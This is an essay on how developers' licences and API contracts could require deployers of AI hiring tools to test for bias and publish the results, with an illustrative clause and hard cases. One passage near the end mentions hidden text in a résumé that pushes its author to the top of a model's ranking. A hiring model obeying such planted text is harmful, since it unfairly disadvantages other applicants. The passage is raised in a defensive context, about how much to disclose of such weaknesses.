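# Licence terms and contracts as a way to require evaluation disclosure by AI deployers

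## Developers, deployers and the contracts between them

Organisations that train AI models usually attach terms to their use, through a licence for people who download a model or a service contract for people who use it over the internet. These terms can forbid particular uses, from human trafficking to writing fake reviews. They could also impose positive duties. A developer could, for instance, license its model only to those who agree to test their finished product for safety and publish the results. Legislatures can impose the same duty by statute, but developers can impose it by contract without legislation, and the contract can cover users in other countries.

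How much a contract can achieve depends partly on who is party to it, because few AI products come from a single organisation. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched over 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations that supply each other with models, data, computing power and money, many of them in several roles. They argue that responsibility for a system becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce it. Their map is incomplete for this purpose because it draws on news reports, press releases and company blogs, where private deals seldom appear.

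### Three parties and two routes

A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, can involve three organisations. A developer trains a general-purpose language model and releases it as an open-weight model, meaning that others can download its trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and run it on their own machines. A software firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of the firm's own examples, here résumés paired with job descriptions and ratings. The firm then sells the result to an employer, whose recruiters feed in the applications for a vacancy, get back a ranking, and interview the people near the top.

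Similar products exist. LinkedIn adapted Meta's open-weight Llama into a model called EON-8B and put it into Hiring Assistant, a product for recruiters, where it matched candidates to job requirements 4% more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, according to ZenML's *Domain-Adapted Foundation Models for Enterprise-Scale LLM Deployment*, a summary of LinkedIn's own account. Smaller organisations can do this work too. *Augmented Fine-Tuned LLMs for Enhanced Recruitment Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning four open-weight models for recruitment with low-cost methods.

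The software firm could build much the same product without downloading the model, and the employer may never notice the difference. In this case, the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The firm's software sends each résumé and job description there through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and receives a score in return.

Some firms use one developer's model through an API and another's open-weight model to build a single product, so they may have agreed to both an API contract and a licence. *LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn built a tool that tells job seekers whether their fit with a vacancy is low, medium or high. The team first prompted a proprietary model, such as GPT-4o, to rate pairs of profiles and jobs and explain each rating. Expert annotators kept the good answers, and the team used these to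 fine-tune a model from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family. From that model it trained smaller Qwen2.5 models that could answer quickly enough for a live website.

Here, the developer is the organisation that trains a model and sets the first terms on its use. The software firm is a downstream developer because it modifies someone else's model, or builds a product on it, before anyone deploys it. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system on real people. An employer that fine-tunes a model for its own recruiters is both a downstream developer and a deployer. Some statutes define these roles differently.

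An evaluation is a structured test of how a model, or a product built on one, behaves. For résumé screening, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) distinguishes validity, which is whether the system picks the better-qualified candidate on job-relevant grounds, from fairness, which is how it treats different groups of people. The study measures both with newly generated pairs of résumés for which the right answer is known in advance. This avoids a weakness of older methods that checked a model against human recruiters' ratings or past choices. Evaluation disclosure means giving the licensor, a regulator or the public the results of a safety test and enough about its method to judge them. A workable disclosure duty has to be much more detailed than this definition.

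### The licence, the use policy and the API contract

A model licence is permission to copy, run and modify a model. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a software firm accepts the terms by clicking a button or using the model. It may then alter the model and pass it on, but anyone it passes the model to must also receive a copy of the agreement, and the firm must display the words "Built with Llama". The firm is solely responsible for deciding whether its use of the model is appropriate.

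The list of forbidden uses is generally in a separate acceptable-use policy, which the licence incorporates by reference, as Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* does. Most entries in such a policy are prohibitions, but a few are closer to duties. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, forbids failing to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". Because this covers only known dangers, a firm that has never looked for dangers may have none to disclose.

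Developers can also limit what people do with a model through training. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the harms Meta tried to train out of Llama 2 correspond closely to the list in that model's use policy. But because the policy is a promise by the person using the model, it could also cover running tests and publishing them, which training the model cannot require.

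An API contract governs access to a service, and the customer may need no model licence because it receives no copy of the model. The cloud company Databricks publishes a table of the terms for the models it hosts. The table lists both a licence and a use policy for Llama models, but for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lists a usage policy and marks the licence "N/A". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the customer to build the model into products for its own clients. The customer must follow the usage policy, answer reasonable requests for information about its compliance, and evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its use case. The terms do not prescribe a method for that evaluation or require the customer to publish it.

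On both routes, the software firm deals with the developer. The employer's contract is with the software firm, and the employer may not know whose model it is using.

In practice, the routes differ mainly in what the developer can do when someone breaks the terms. On the API route, the model never leaves the developer's servers. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer, or any of the customer's users, is violating the usage policy, and a ranking tool that depends on Claude would then stop working. Anthropic may also end the contract without giving a reason, or change its terms, on 30 days' notice. It could therefore add a testing duty that applies to firms that signed up years earlier.

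The power to cut off access is strong but rather blunt. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company's access to more than 60 accounts and later restored it. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. Such a mistake would immediately affect an employer halfway through a hiring round, even though the employer had no part in the dispute.

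A licensor of downloaded weights cannot switch off the model this way. Meta may terminate the Llama 3.2 licence if the software firm breaches it, and the firm must then "delete and cease use of" the model. But Meta depends on the firm to delete its copy, which runs on machines that Meta does not control. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* quotes Meta advertising local models that work "with or without an internet connection". Meta could go to court, but it would first have to learn of the breach, and none of the résumés or rankings pass through its servers.

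Hosting companies complicate this, because a firm can also rent an open-weight model from them. After the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven providers were soon offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Each host can cut off its own customers, but Moonshot cannot do so directly. Moonshot does have leverage over the larger hosts, because its licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. The purpose looks commercial, but a developer could use the same kind of agreement to pass on a duty to test.

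Other open-weight models carry hardly any terms. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. But it makes safety duties harder to attach to the model, because Meta has given up the licence of its own that could have contained them.

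### Why the developer's own tests do not settle the matter

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that having developers publish the results of their pre-release tests is not enough for fairness. They observe that researchers disagree about what fairness is but broadly agree that it depends on context, and a general-purpose model by definition serves many contexts. The same model can look fair in one use and do harm in another, depending on whom it affects, what decision is at stake and how an organisation builds it into its work.

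Unfairness can arise in a model, when its outputs differ between groups; in the system of staff and procedures that turns those outputs into decisions; and in society, where the effects of many such decisions accumulate. A developer can measure a good deal about the model before release, but it cannot know whether a particular employer's recruiters will treat a hiring model's ranking as one opinion among several or never read past the first page.

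They argue that removing bias from the model at the start would not solve the problem either. A model "debiased" so that it never produces racist language may be useless for finding racially restrictive covenants in old property deeds, the clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. They also stress how little anyone yet understands about how training choices affect a fine-tuned product.

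Two audits of résumé screening provide some evidence for this argument. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports a test of four language models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles, using six ways of asking for a judgement. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in a candidate's qualifications better than a pass or fail did. When the models compared candidates, the order of presentation affected the answer. The software firm chooses whether to ask for a score or a comparison, so a developer's test of the model alone could easily miss the problem.

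*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares fourteen models as hiring screeners, using a method from field experiments on discrimination by employers. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Every later model either showed no racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and the later models either showed no gender gap or favoured women. One model is weak evidence about its whole generation, and the gaps are small. Still, a firm that changes the model in its product may reverse the direction of the bias, and a test of the old model would not detect this. The audit also supports a role for developers, who could measure and publish these differences between models themselves.

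Raman and colleagues accordingly divide the work between providers and deployers, though they use these terms a little differently. Their "provider" is anyone who makes a general-purpose model available, whether as weights or through an API, and their "deployer" is anyone who integrates a model into an application. In the hiring example, the deployer is primarily the software firm. Their claim that deployers are closer to real conditions therefore supports testing by the firm at least as much as testing by the employer.

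They ask providers to study how development decisions affect fairness later on or, if they lack the resources, to disclose enough for outsiders to do so. Providers should also disclose whom they supply, because otherwise provider and deployer can each blame the other when something goes wrong.

They ask more of deployers, who should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system stores and personalises information, and what people use it for, including whether anyone has modified the underlying model. In hiring, the first item would need adapting, because the users are recruiters and the people at risk are the applicants. Deployers should also evaluate their systems before and after release, on real and synthetic data, with both outside evaluators and their own staff.

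Raman and colleagues would not require deployers to make all of this public, and would let them share demographic data only with auditors and government agencies. They also worry about burdening small companies. They do not expect the market alone to produce these disclosures, and they call for regulation to require them.

Firms already test what they sell, but they choose what to test for. Fu and colleagues evaluated LinkedIn's job-fit tool for accuracy and speed, then measured a 0.24% rise in the rate at which people applied for jobs. They do not name fairness between groups of candidates as one of the dimensions they evaluated. In its model card for Llama 4, as reproduced by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, Meta advises those who build on the model to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". A firm can ignore this advice without breaking a promise,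 unless a clause in the licence or the API contract requires the testing. Can such a clause make the software firm, or an employer that has never dealt with the developer, test the ranking tool and publish the results?

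## What a duty to evaluate and disclose must specify

A usable clause has to separate several duties and specify the details of each. A clause that only required the software firm to test its ranking tool for safety and disclose the results would be easy to satisfy and hard to enforce, because the firm could choose the tests, run them once and send the results to whomever it liked.

### Four duties that are easy to run together

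A duty to test requires the firm to evaluate its tool, but not to tell anyone outside the firm what it found. A duty to keep a record requires the firm to write down what it tested, how, and what it found. A duty to hand over results on request lets the licensor read that record, though the licensor may never ask for it. Only a duty to publish makes the results available to employers, applicants and journalists.

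A contract can impose some of these duties without the others. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, require evaluation but not publication. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) likewise lists testing, documentation and reporting separately among the duties that a law could place on people who modify models.

Published guidance tends to go no further than testing and record-keeping. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), later expanded to cover people who adapt open models, recommends documenting an evaluation's methods, results and limitations, and the steps taken to fix problems. It gives the organisation that releases a model the main responsibility for general safety testing, while those who adapt the model or build applications take the lead on measures specific to a use, including ongoing checks for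 bias in outputs. Under that division, the software firm would be responsible for testing the ranking tool for bias.

Partnership on AI treats several related measures as separate, and a contract should too. A responsible AI licence bans listed harmful uses. A firm can break a ban on discrimination without knowing it, because the ban does not require the firm to check for discrimination. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Partnership on AI's summary of a 2024 workshop, distinguishes misuse, which is intentional, from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions. A duty to test is better suited to reckless use than a ban, which mainly addresses misuse.

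Telling applicants that software ranks them gives them no information about how well it ranks them. Incident reporting starts only once somebody notices harm, and a biased ranking may never be noticed because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Even the "transparency reports" that Partnership on AI recommends would contain figures on usage and violations but no test results.

### The elements of a clause

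The clause must first specify who it binds. Williams and colleagues want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and does not cover too many people, and they find drawbacks in every option they consider. The number of employees is easy to count but is a poor guide to risk. A threshold based on computing power would miss fine-tuning that needs little computing power but strips out a model's safeguards, and a firm could stop just below the threshold. Williams and colleagues also leave out organisations that use a model without modifying it, which would exclude many employers. For hiring, a criterion based on use seems better. The clause could bind anyone who builds or uses a tool to rank real applicants.

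The duty must also specify when it arises. First use is an obvious trigger, but later changes to the product may also call for evaluation. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that existing rules often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it. The paper proposes three triggers with different consequences. A large shift in what a system can do, or in what it refuses to do, would require full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in its behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component around the model, such as a filter, would require an entry in a disclosed log. For a ranking tool, a change to the prompt (the written instructions that accompany each résumé) may warrant full re-evaluation, given the earlier finding that how a model is asked for a judgement affects its answer.

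Choosing the tests is harder. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends public benchmarks for some risks but none for bias in decisions, because each use has its own definition of fairness. It instead describes two methods. Parity testing compares outcomes between groups, and most of its measures need test cases with known right answers. Perturbation testing changes a single detail, such as the candidate's gender, and checks whether the recommendation changes, so it doesn't need known right answers.

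The choice of measure can decide whether a tool looks fair. Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group are qualified. It recommends 40 men and 40 women. These equal selection rates pass the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's rate below 80% of the reference group's may indicate bias. But if 36 of the recommended men and only 20 of the recommended women are qualified, the tool has recommended 72% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women, along with 8% of the unqualified men and 40% of the unqualified women. IMDA notes that no tool can do best on every fairness measure at once, so a clause that requires only evidence of fairness lets the firm pick the most flattering measure.

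A ranking doesn't divide candidates into accepted and rejected, so the tester must also set a cut-off. More generally, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to test under conditions close to real use. The Network, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, observes that one hiring business may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones.

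Outside testers are more credible than the firm's own staff, though the staff know the product. IMDA describes how the assurance company Asenion tested a Taiwanese interview-scoring tool by giving invented candidates identical answers and varying only their gender and race. A clause could require an accredited tester where a suitable accreditation scheme exists. Singapore announced one in May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

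However, outside testers may need permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine API providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that workshop participants called for legal protections for third-party evaluators. A developer that requires independent tests should at least permit them in the same contract.

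The clause should list what a published report must contain and set a deadline for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, offers a useful format. It grades each criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). A licensor could write a similar checklist for AI used in hiring. The clause must also specify what the firm may withhold and what happens if it does not comply.

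### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own and does not come from any existing licence. The "Licensor" is the developer, the "Supplier" is the software firm, and the time limits are arbitrary.

> 1. This clause binds a Supplier, meaning anyone who uses the Model, modified or not, to build a tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants for real jobs. Paragraph 7 concerns Employers, meaning those who use such a tool to choose applicants. An organisation that does both has both sets of duties.
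> 2. The Supplier must test the whole tool before its first use on real applicants, before changing the model, prompts or scoring method, and at least once a year. Every month it must rerun a fixed sample of the tests. If the results shift by more than a margin set in advance, it must repeat the full test within 30 days. The Licensor permits the Supplier and any outside tester to run these tests.
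> 3. For each full test, the Supplier must report, by sex and ethnicity at least, the share of all applicants, of qualified applicants and of unqualified applicants that the tool recommends. It must also report how often changing only the details that reveal a person's group alters the recommendation. The Supplier must write down its cut-off and pass marks before testing.
> 4. The Supplier must keep a full record of every test run, including abandoned ones, for three years, and give it to the Licensor within 14 days of a written request.
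> 5. Within 30 days of each full test, the Supplier must publish the date, the versions tested, who ran the test, the method, sample sizes, pass marks, results, known limitations and any changes made in response.
> 6. The published report may omit personal data, unpublished test questions and details that would help someone manipulate the tool. It must state what kind of material it omits and why.
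> 7. The Supplier must require each Employer, by contract, to check that a current report is public before using the tool, and to tell the Supplier how its recruiters use the rankings.
> 8. A Supplier that breaches this clause has 30 days after notice to correct the breach. After that, it may not use the Model in the tool until it complies. A poor result is not a breach if the Supplier reports it honestly.

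Paragraph 7 is a flow-down clause, which requires the recipient to impose a duty on the next party. It is needed because the developer has no contract with the employer. The clause does not stop the firm from selling a tool that fails its own tests; that would require a separate ban. Paragraph 8 provides only for suspension, although a court might grant other remedies.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes the model on a few hundred résumés over a weekend and uploads the result. The clause does not apply, because the hobbyist has not built a tool for real vacancies. This seems right, since a full test could cost far more than the project. But if a shopkeeper downloads the fine-tuned model and uses it to sort job applications, the shopkeeper becomes both Supplier and Employer and must meet every duty in the clause, despite knowing little about how the hobbyist trained the model.

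Exempting small businesses would help the shopkeeper but not the applicants. Williams and colleagues suggest making duties proportionate to the modification, so that someone who changes a model only has to add to its existing documentation. The clause could require a short note from the hobbyist on the training data and any safeguards removed. It could let the shopkeeper run only the perturbation test, which does not require applicants already marked as qualified or unqualified. IMDA also accepts testing on a well-chosen subset when resources are limited.

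A hospital might adopt the same clause for a model that ranks patients by urgency, and its own patients' records would be the best test data. Paragraph 6 keeps those records out of the published report, but the hospital would also have to merge or omit very small groups, because a result about two patients can reveal who they are. Paragraph 4 is a more serious problem because it gives the licensor the full record, with no exception for personal data.

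A better version would give the licensor the method and aggregate results, and let an independent reviewer inspect the patient records inside the hospital. Raman and colleagues propose a similar limit for demographic data. Invented records would avoid much of the difficulty, but they may lack the gaps and contradictions of real ones. If the hospital reaches the model through an API, testing with real records sends them to the provider, so the hospital must first settle whether it may share them.

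The clause also assumes that the firm knows when its model changes, but a firm that reaches the model through an API may not. Abraham and Bucknall examined public documentation from nine providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. One person scored the providers and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers what providers disclose, so it cannot show how often they make undisclosed changes.

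Paragraph 2 includes a monthly sample because the software firm cannot test before a change that nobody has announced. If the duty arose only when the firm learned of a change, the firm would have a reason not to look for changes. Meta's rule about disclosing "known dangers" has the same weakness. A small sample will still miss subtle changes.

Choosing a dated version helps, but the provider can still alter the filters or hidden instructions around it. The provider is better placed to solve this problem, by promising stable versions and notice of changes. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its files, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. If a developer demands test reports but keeps the right to change the model without notice, it makes those reports unreliable.

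Finally, some results would help an attacker if published. A test might reveal that one line of hidden text in a résumé sends its author to the top of the ranking, and publishing that line would show every applicant how to do it. Paragraph 6 lets the firm leave the line out, but the firm should still report that the weakness exists, how often the trick worked and whether there is a fix.

The exception is too loose as drafted, because a firm could describe almost any embarrassing result as useful to attackers. It should never cover the comparisons between groups in paragraph 3, and for a ranking tool it could expire after, say, 90 days. It should not expire for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since those details may stay dangerous for years. For those tests, the public would have to rely on a reviewer who can see the full results.

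### What the wording encourages

A duty to carry out "appropriate testing" favours firms that test least, because a firm could run twenty résumés through the tool, notice nothing odd and declare that it had complied. A court could not easily work out what counts as appropriate from industry custom. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A clause could instead prescribe a procedure for designing the test. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published a draft of such a procedure that year, a four-stage method for building customised assessments.

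Naming one fixed benchmark creates the opposite problem, because firms can tune their products to it. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may do well on reference tests while their systems drift in areas the tests don't cover. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders some that are not public, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. The International Network also recommends keeping test questions or answers private, since a model that has trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen ones. But secret tests are harder for the public to check, and results from changing tests are harder to compare from year to year. The illustrative clause fixes the measures and lets the tester choose the résumés. A firm could still choose easy ones, but the licensor could see this in the record.

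A firm could also run a good test ten times and publish the best result, or lower the pass threshold after a failure. IMDA therefore advises setting thresholds before testing and documenting the evidence for any later change. The International Network wants evaluators to record every revision of a test, why it was made and how it affected the results. Paragraphs 3 and 4 turn this advice into duties.

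Honest reporting may still be riskier for the firm. If a published report shows that the tool finds 72% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. A competitor that never tested has no such report. Williams and colleagues note that plaintiffs struggle to prove that AI developers failed to take reasonable care, because the developers hold most of the information. Published results would help plaintiffs, so a firm may prefer tests that are unlikely to find much.

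The evidence can also help the firm. Williams and colleagues suggest that government guidance might affect how courts assess reasonable care. If so, a firm that followed the guidance and fixed the problems it found would have a record to show. Under paragraph 8, an honestly reported poor result is not a breach, which removes another deterrent. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) also protects candid reports in a licence of its own. But these protections restrain only the licensor, so rejected applicants, who have not signed the licence, could still sue.

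## Disclosure duties in open model licences

Two open licences come close to the illustrative clause. Ai2's required anyone releasing a modified model to report its intended use. The licence from BigCode, an open research collaboration, requires anyone sharing a modified model to document it to the same standard as the original. Neither requires a specific test. Both belong to a family of licences created to forbid harmful uses, which explains much of what they leave out.

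### How responsible AI licences work

*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers first proposed licences with behavioural-use clauses in 2018. These clauses forbid listed uses. The RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses) initiative began promoting such licences in 2019, and its first ones covered source code and finished software. In May 2022 it helped write a licence for BLOOM, a large language model from the BigScience research workshop. Several later licences borrowed from that text.

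*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) sets out the case for behavioural-use licences. Many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation tended to lag behind the technology. Developers could already use intellectual property and contract law to control what others did with their work. A licence also gave worried developers an alternative to withholding a model, which OpenAI had done with the full version of GPT-2.

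Contractor and colleagues' examples start from tests the developer has already run. IBM had published fact sheets on several of its models, and one showed that a weather model did very badly on data from outside the northeastern United States. They therefore drafted a clause forbidding forecasts for anywhere else. For an object detector with known weaknesses, they drafted a clause requiring anyone who sublicenses it to display its limitations prominently. In both cases the developer informs the user about the model's performance. Requiring the software firm to test its ranking tool would send information the other way, and Contractor and colleagues say little about this in the founding paper. They do suggest annual audits or periodic reports where a licensor would struggle to detect violations, but these would cover how the licensee uses the technology, not how well it works.

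RAIL later defined its licences as ones that restrict certain uses and require anyone who passes on the model, or something derived from it, to impose at least the same restrictions. An "OpenRAIL" licence also makes the model free of charge and lets people relicense their modified versions on any terms that keep the restrictions. The letters at the end of a licence's name show what the restrictions cover, such as M for the model in "OpenRAIL-M".

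The second feature creates a problem for a testing duty, because licensees have to pass on only the use restrictions. If a developer put the duty in a separate paragraph of an OpenRAIL licence, the software firm could fine-tune the model, test it, and then license the result to a second firm on terms that keep every use restriction but omit the testing duty.

Drafting the duty as a use restriction could largely solve this problem. The licence could forbid anyone to rank job applicants with the model unless a current test report is public, instead of ordering the firm to test. Anyone who passed on the model would then have to pass on this restriction with the others. RAIL licences already contain a clause of this form for medicine.

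### What the licence generator offers

In March 2024 the RAIL initiative's researchers launched a web tool for building licences from standard parts. The user chooses what to license and on what general terms, then picks from fifteen optional clauses. Every licence also includes ten compulsory clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 308 licences that people had made with the tool by May 2025.

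None of the 25 clauses requires the licensee to test anything. These five come nearest, or matter most for hiring:

| Clause | What it forbids | Share of licences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Discrimination or other harmful conduct in employment, credit, housing and similar services | 18% |
| 12 | Fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, unless the user discloses the effect and provides an appeal | 100% (compulsory) |
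| 16 | Medical advice or clinical decisions without any necessary outside accreditation of the system, with exceptions for supervised research and professional oversight | 100% (compulsory) |
| 18 | Medical advice without outside human validation of that advice | 14% |
| 24 | Deceiving others, including by failing to tell end users about known dangers | 25% |

Clause 16 comes closest to requiring testing. An accrediting body would normally want evidence that a medical system works, so a hospital that needed accreditation would probably have to provide some. But the clause applies only where accreditation is "necessary", so the standard depends on whatever other rules exist, and the hospital does not have to publish the evidence. Clause 18 calls for a person to check the advice, which would reveal little about how often the system is wrong overall.

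Clause 24 was the most popular optional clause, but only a quarter of licences included it. This is weak evidence about whether licensors want disclosure, because the options included no testing clause and the count covers all licences created, some of which may never have been attached to a model.

### Ai2's reports on intended uses

Ai2 went further than the standard RAIL design by adding a duty to report. Version 2.0 of its *ImpACT License Low Risk*, which took effect on 8 January 2024, covered models and datasets that Ai2 classed as low risk. Before releasing a derivative, the licensee had to complete a "Derivative Impact Report" or send Ai2 substantially similar information in writing. The licence defined derivatives to include both fine-tuned models and new models trained on the original's outputs.

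Licensees had to report little. The licence requires them to state the derivative's intended uses. Ai2 described the report as a "light-and-quick" version of a model card, the document that usually accompanies a model and describes its properties. On the form, licensees gave a name, an email address, the intended use and basic information about how they had developed the derivative, which Ai2 expected to take a few minutes. Ai2 called it a good-faith reporting tool and relied on people's honesty. For the ranking tool, "screening job applicants" might have been an adequate answer to the main question, about intended use, even if the software firm had never checked how the tool treated women.

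Still, several features of the report could also work in a duty to disclose test results. It came before release, when problems are easiest to fix. Ai2 could publish it without asking for further permission, and planned to show reports on its website. The licensee also had to make good-faith efforts to give the same information freely to people who might use the derivative. Ai2's guidance, though not the licence, called for a report after a substantial update.

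Ai2 tried to protect people who reported candidly. If a licensee sued a third party over information in that party's report, the licensee's licence ended the day the lawsuit began. A rival software firm that relied on Ai2's models would therefore have lost the right to use them if it took the report to court. The protection is rather crude because the termination clause has no exception for false reports, although Ai2 said it was meant to avoid penalising disclosures made in good faith. An employer that used an Ai2 model elsewhere in its business could have lost that licence by suing over a report that had misled it.

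The remedies for a missing report were weaker than those for a forbidden use. Ai2 could end the licence over any serious breach that the licensee did not correct within 30 days of notice, presumably including a failure to report. But it could post a public notice naming the violator only if it had ended the licence over a forbidden use. The licensee's agreement that Ai2 could seek an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, also covered only forbidden uses. Ai2 might have sought other remedies for a missing report under the general law, but nothing in the licence would have helped it do so.

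Even after termination, the firm might have been able to keep using its ranking tool. A licensee that lost its licence had to stop using Ai2's original model and delete it. But the licence expressly required it to stop using derivatives only if they violated the use restrictions, and an unreported ranking tool might not violate them. Ai2 could have replied that permission to use derivatives ended with the rest of the licence, and that the firm owned its derivative only "subject to" compliance. Better drafting would have settled the question, which the text leaves open.

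The reporting duty also reached few deployers. An employer that fine-tuned a model for its own recruiters and released nothing did not have to report anything. The gap is more obvious in Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024), which bars licensees from distributing the model or any derivative and so omits the reporting clause. Subject to the listed restrictions, a company could still use a high-risk model internally, including to make decisions about people.

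Ai2's list of forbidden uses comes closer to a testing duty than the report does. It bars fully automated decision-making by anyone who has not done the "requisite diligence" and put in place safeguards, in line with industry best practice, against harms that include bias towards historically disadvantaged groups. A firm could hardly do this without testing. Because this is a use restriction, the stronger remedies apply and the licensee must pass it on. However, it covers only decisions without a human in the loop, so an employer whose recruiters glance at each ranking could argue that it does not apply. It also leaves "requisite" undefined and does not require the firm to show its diligence to anyone. Ai2 required disclosure in a separate clause, but that clause does not cover the diligence.

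Ai2 released Dolma, its best-known dataset and a large collection of text for training language models, under an ImpACT licence in August 2023. On 15 April 2024, Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) announced a move to ODC-BY, a standard data licence that requires little more than attribution. Ai2 said it switched because researchers had used Dolma in unexpected ways, such as training multilingual models and working out what data closed models had learned from, and these uses needed a more flexible licence. People who already had Dolma could use it under the new terms without downloading it again.

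The use restrictions in Ai2's ImpACT licence, and the duty to write them into every later licence, were probably a greater nuisance to researchers than the reports. Ai2 did not mention the reports when it announced Dolma's switch from ImpACT, and researchers seem unlikely to complain about a form that takes a few minutes. The switch therefore does not show that the reports failed. McDuff and colleagues connect it with Ai2's ability to release its OLMo models, which it trained on Dolma, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Under ImpACT, a model trained on the dataset counted as a derivative, so the dataset's terms would have applied to the model too. Developers who want simple terms for their models would also resist any testing duty attached to data.

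Ai2's experience also shows that an open licensor has to set the duty correctly in the original licence. Ai2 reserved the right to revise the ImpACT licence, but promised that changes would not affect models and data people had already downloaded. It could relax the terms for existing users, as it did with Dolma, but could not have added a testing duty for them. Anthropic, by contrast, can change its API terms for existing customers.

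### BigCode's rule on documentation

BigCode wrote its OpenRAIL-M licence for StarCoder, its code-generating model, but intended the licence to suit any machine-learning model. Under paragraph 5.2, anyone who shares the model or a modified version of it must keep the existing "Explanatory Documentation", such as the model card. Anyone who shares a modified version must also add documentation "of the same or better quality" about the changes.

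BigCode interprets this phrase strictly in its FAQ. The new documentation must inform the public about at least the same characteristics as the original, with similar accuracy. A fine-tuned version of StarCoder needs a model card that has the same sections as StarCoder's own and also describes the modifications. According to BigCode, model cards describe performance and technical limitations, among other things.

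This implies a duty to evaluate. Suppose a developer releases a general language model under the BigCode licence, with a card that reports its scores on several benchmarks and on a test for gender bias. The software firm fine-tunes the model to rank applicants and sells access to the result. The firm's card now needs sections on performance and bias. The firm cannot copy the developer's figures, because fine-tuning may have changed them, which would make the card inaccurate. It has to rerun the tests on its own version and report the results.

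This approach is attractive because the licensor sets the standard by example. A developer that wants bias results from everyone who modifies its model can publish its own first. It doesn't have to write a list of tests or update one as methods improve, because a better model card for its next model raises the standard for every modification of that model. But a developer that publishes a sparse model card can expect only sparse cards in return. The original tests may also be the wrong ones for the modified model's use. A benchmark of general reasoning is weak evidence of whether a hiring tool picks qualified candidates, and a firm could comply in full without reporting the comparisons between groups that matter most in hiring.

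The licence may also not support the FAQ's reading. Paragraph 5.2 refers to documentation of "the changes made to create" the modification, so the firm could argue that it must give a careful account of its training data and methods but no test results. BigCode would point to its FAQ and to the licence's definition of documentation, which concerns the characteristics of the model. But the FAQ is a separate document, and a licensor who wants evaluations would do better to put the word "evaluation" in the licence.

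The duty applies when the model is shared, which the licence defines to include giving a third party access to it as a hosted service, through an API or a website. The software firm therefore still has the duty if it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access to the rankings. BigCode's FAQ treats a coding assistant built on a fine-tuned model as a modification, and a ranking tool built the same way seems to be one too.

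The disclosure duty does not cover private use. An employer that fine-tunes the model for its own recruiters does not share it with a third party, and applicants who only send in résumés do not get access to it. The definition of third parties also excludes companies under common control, so a corporate group could use one tool across all its subsidiaries without documenting it. A firm that writes instructions for the model without modifying it probably only has to pass on the existing model card, although the instructions can substantially affect how applicants are ranked.

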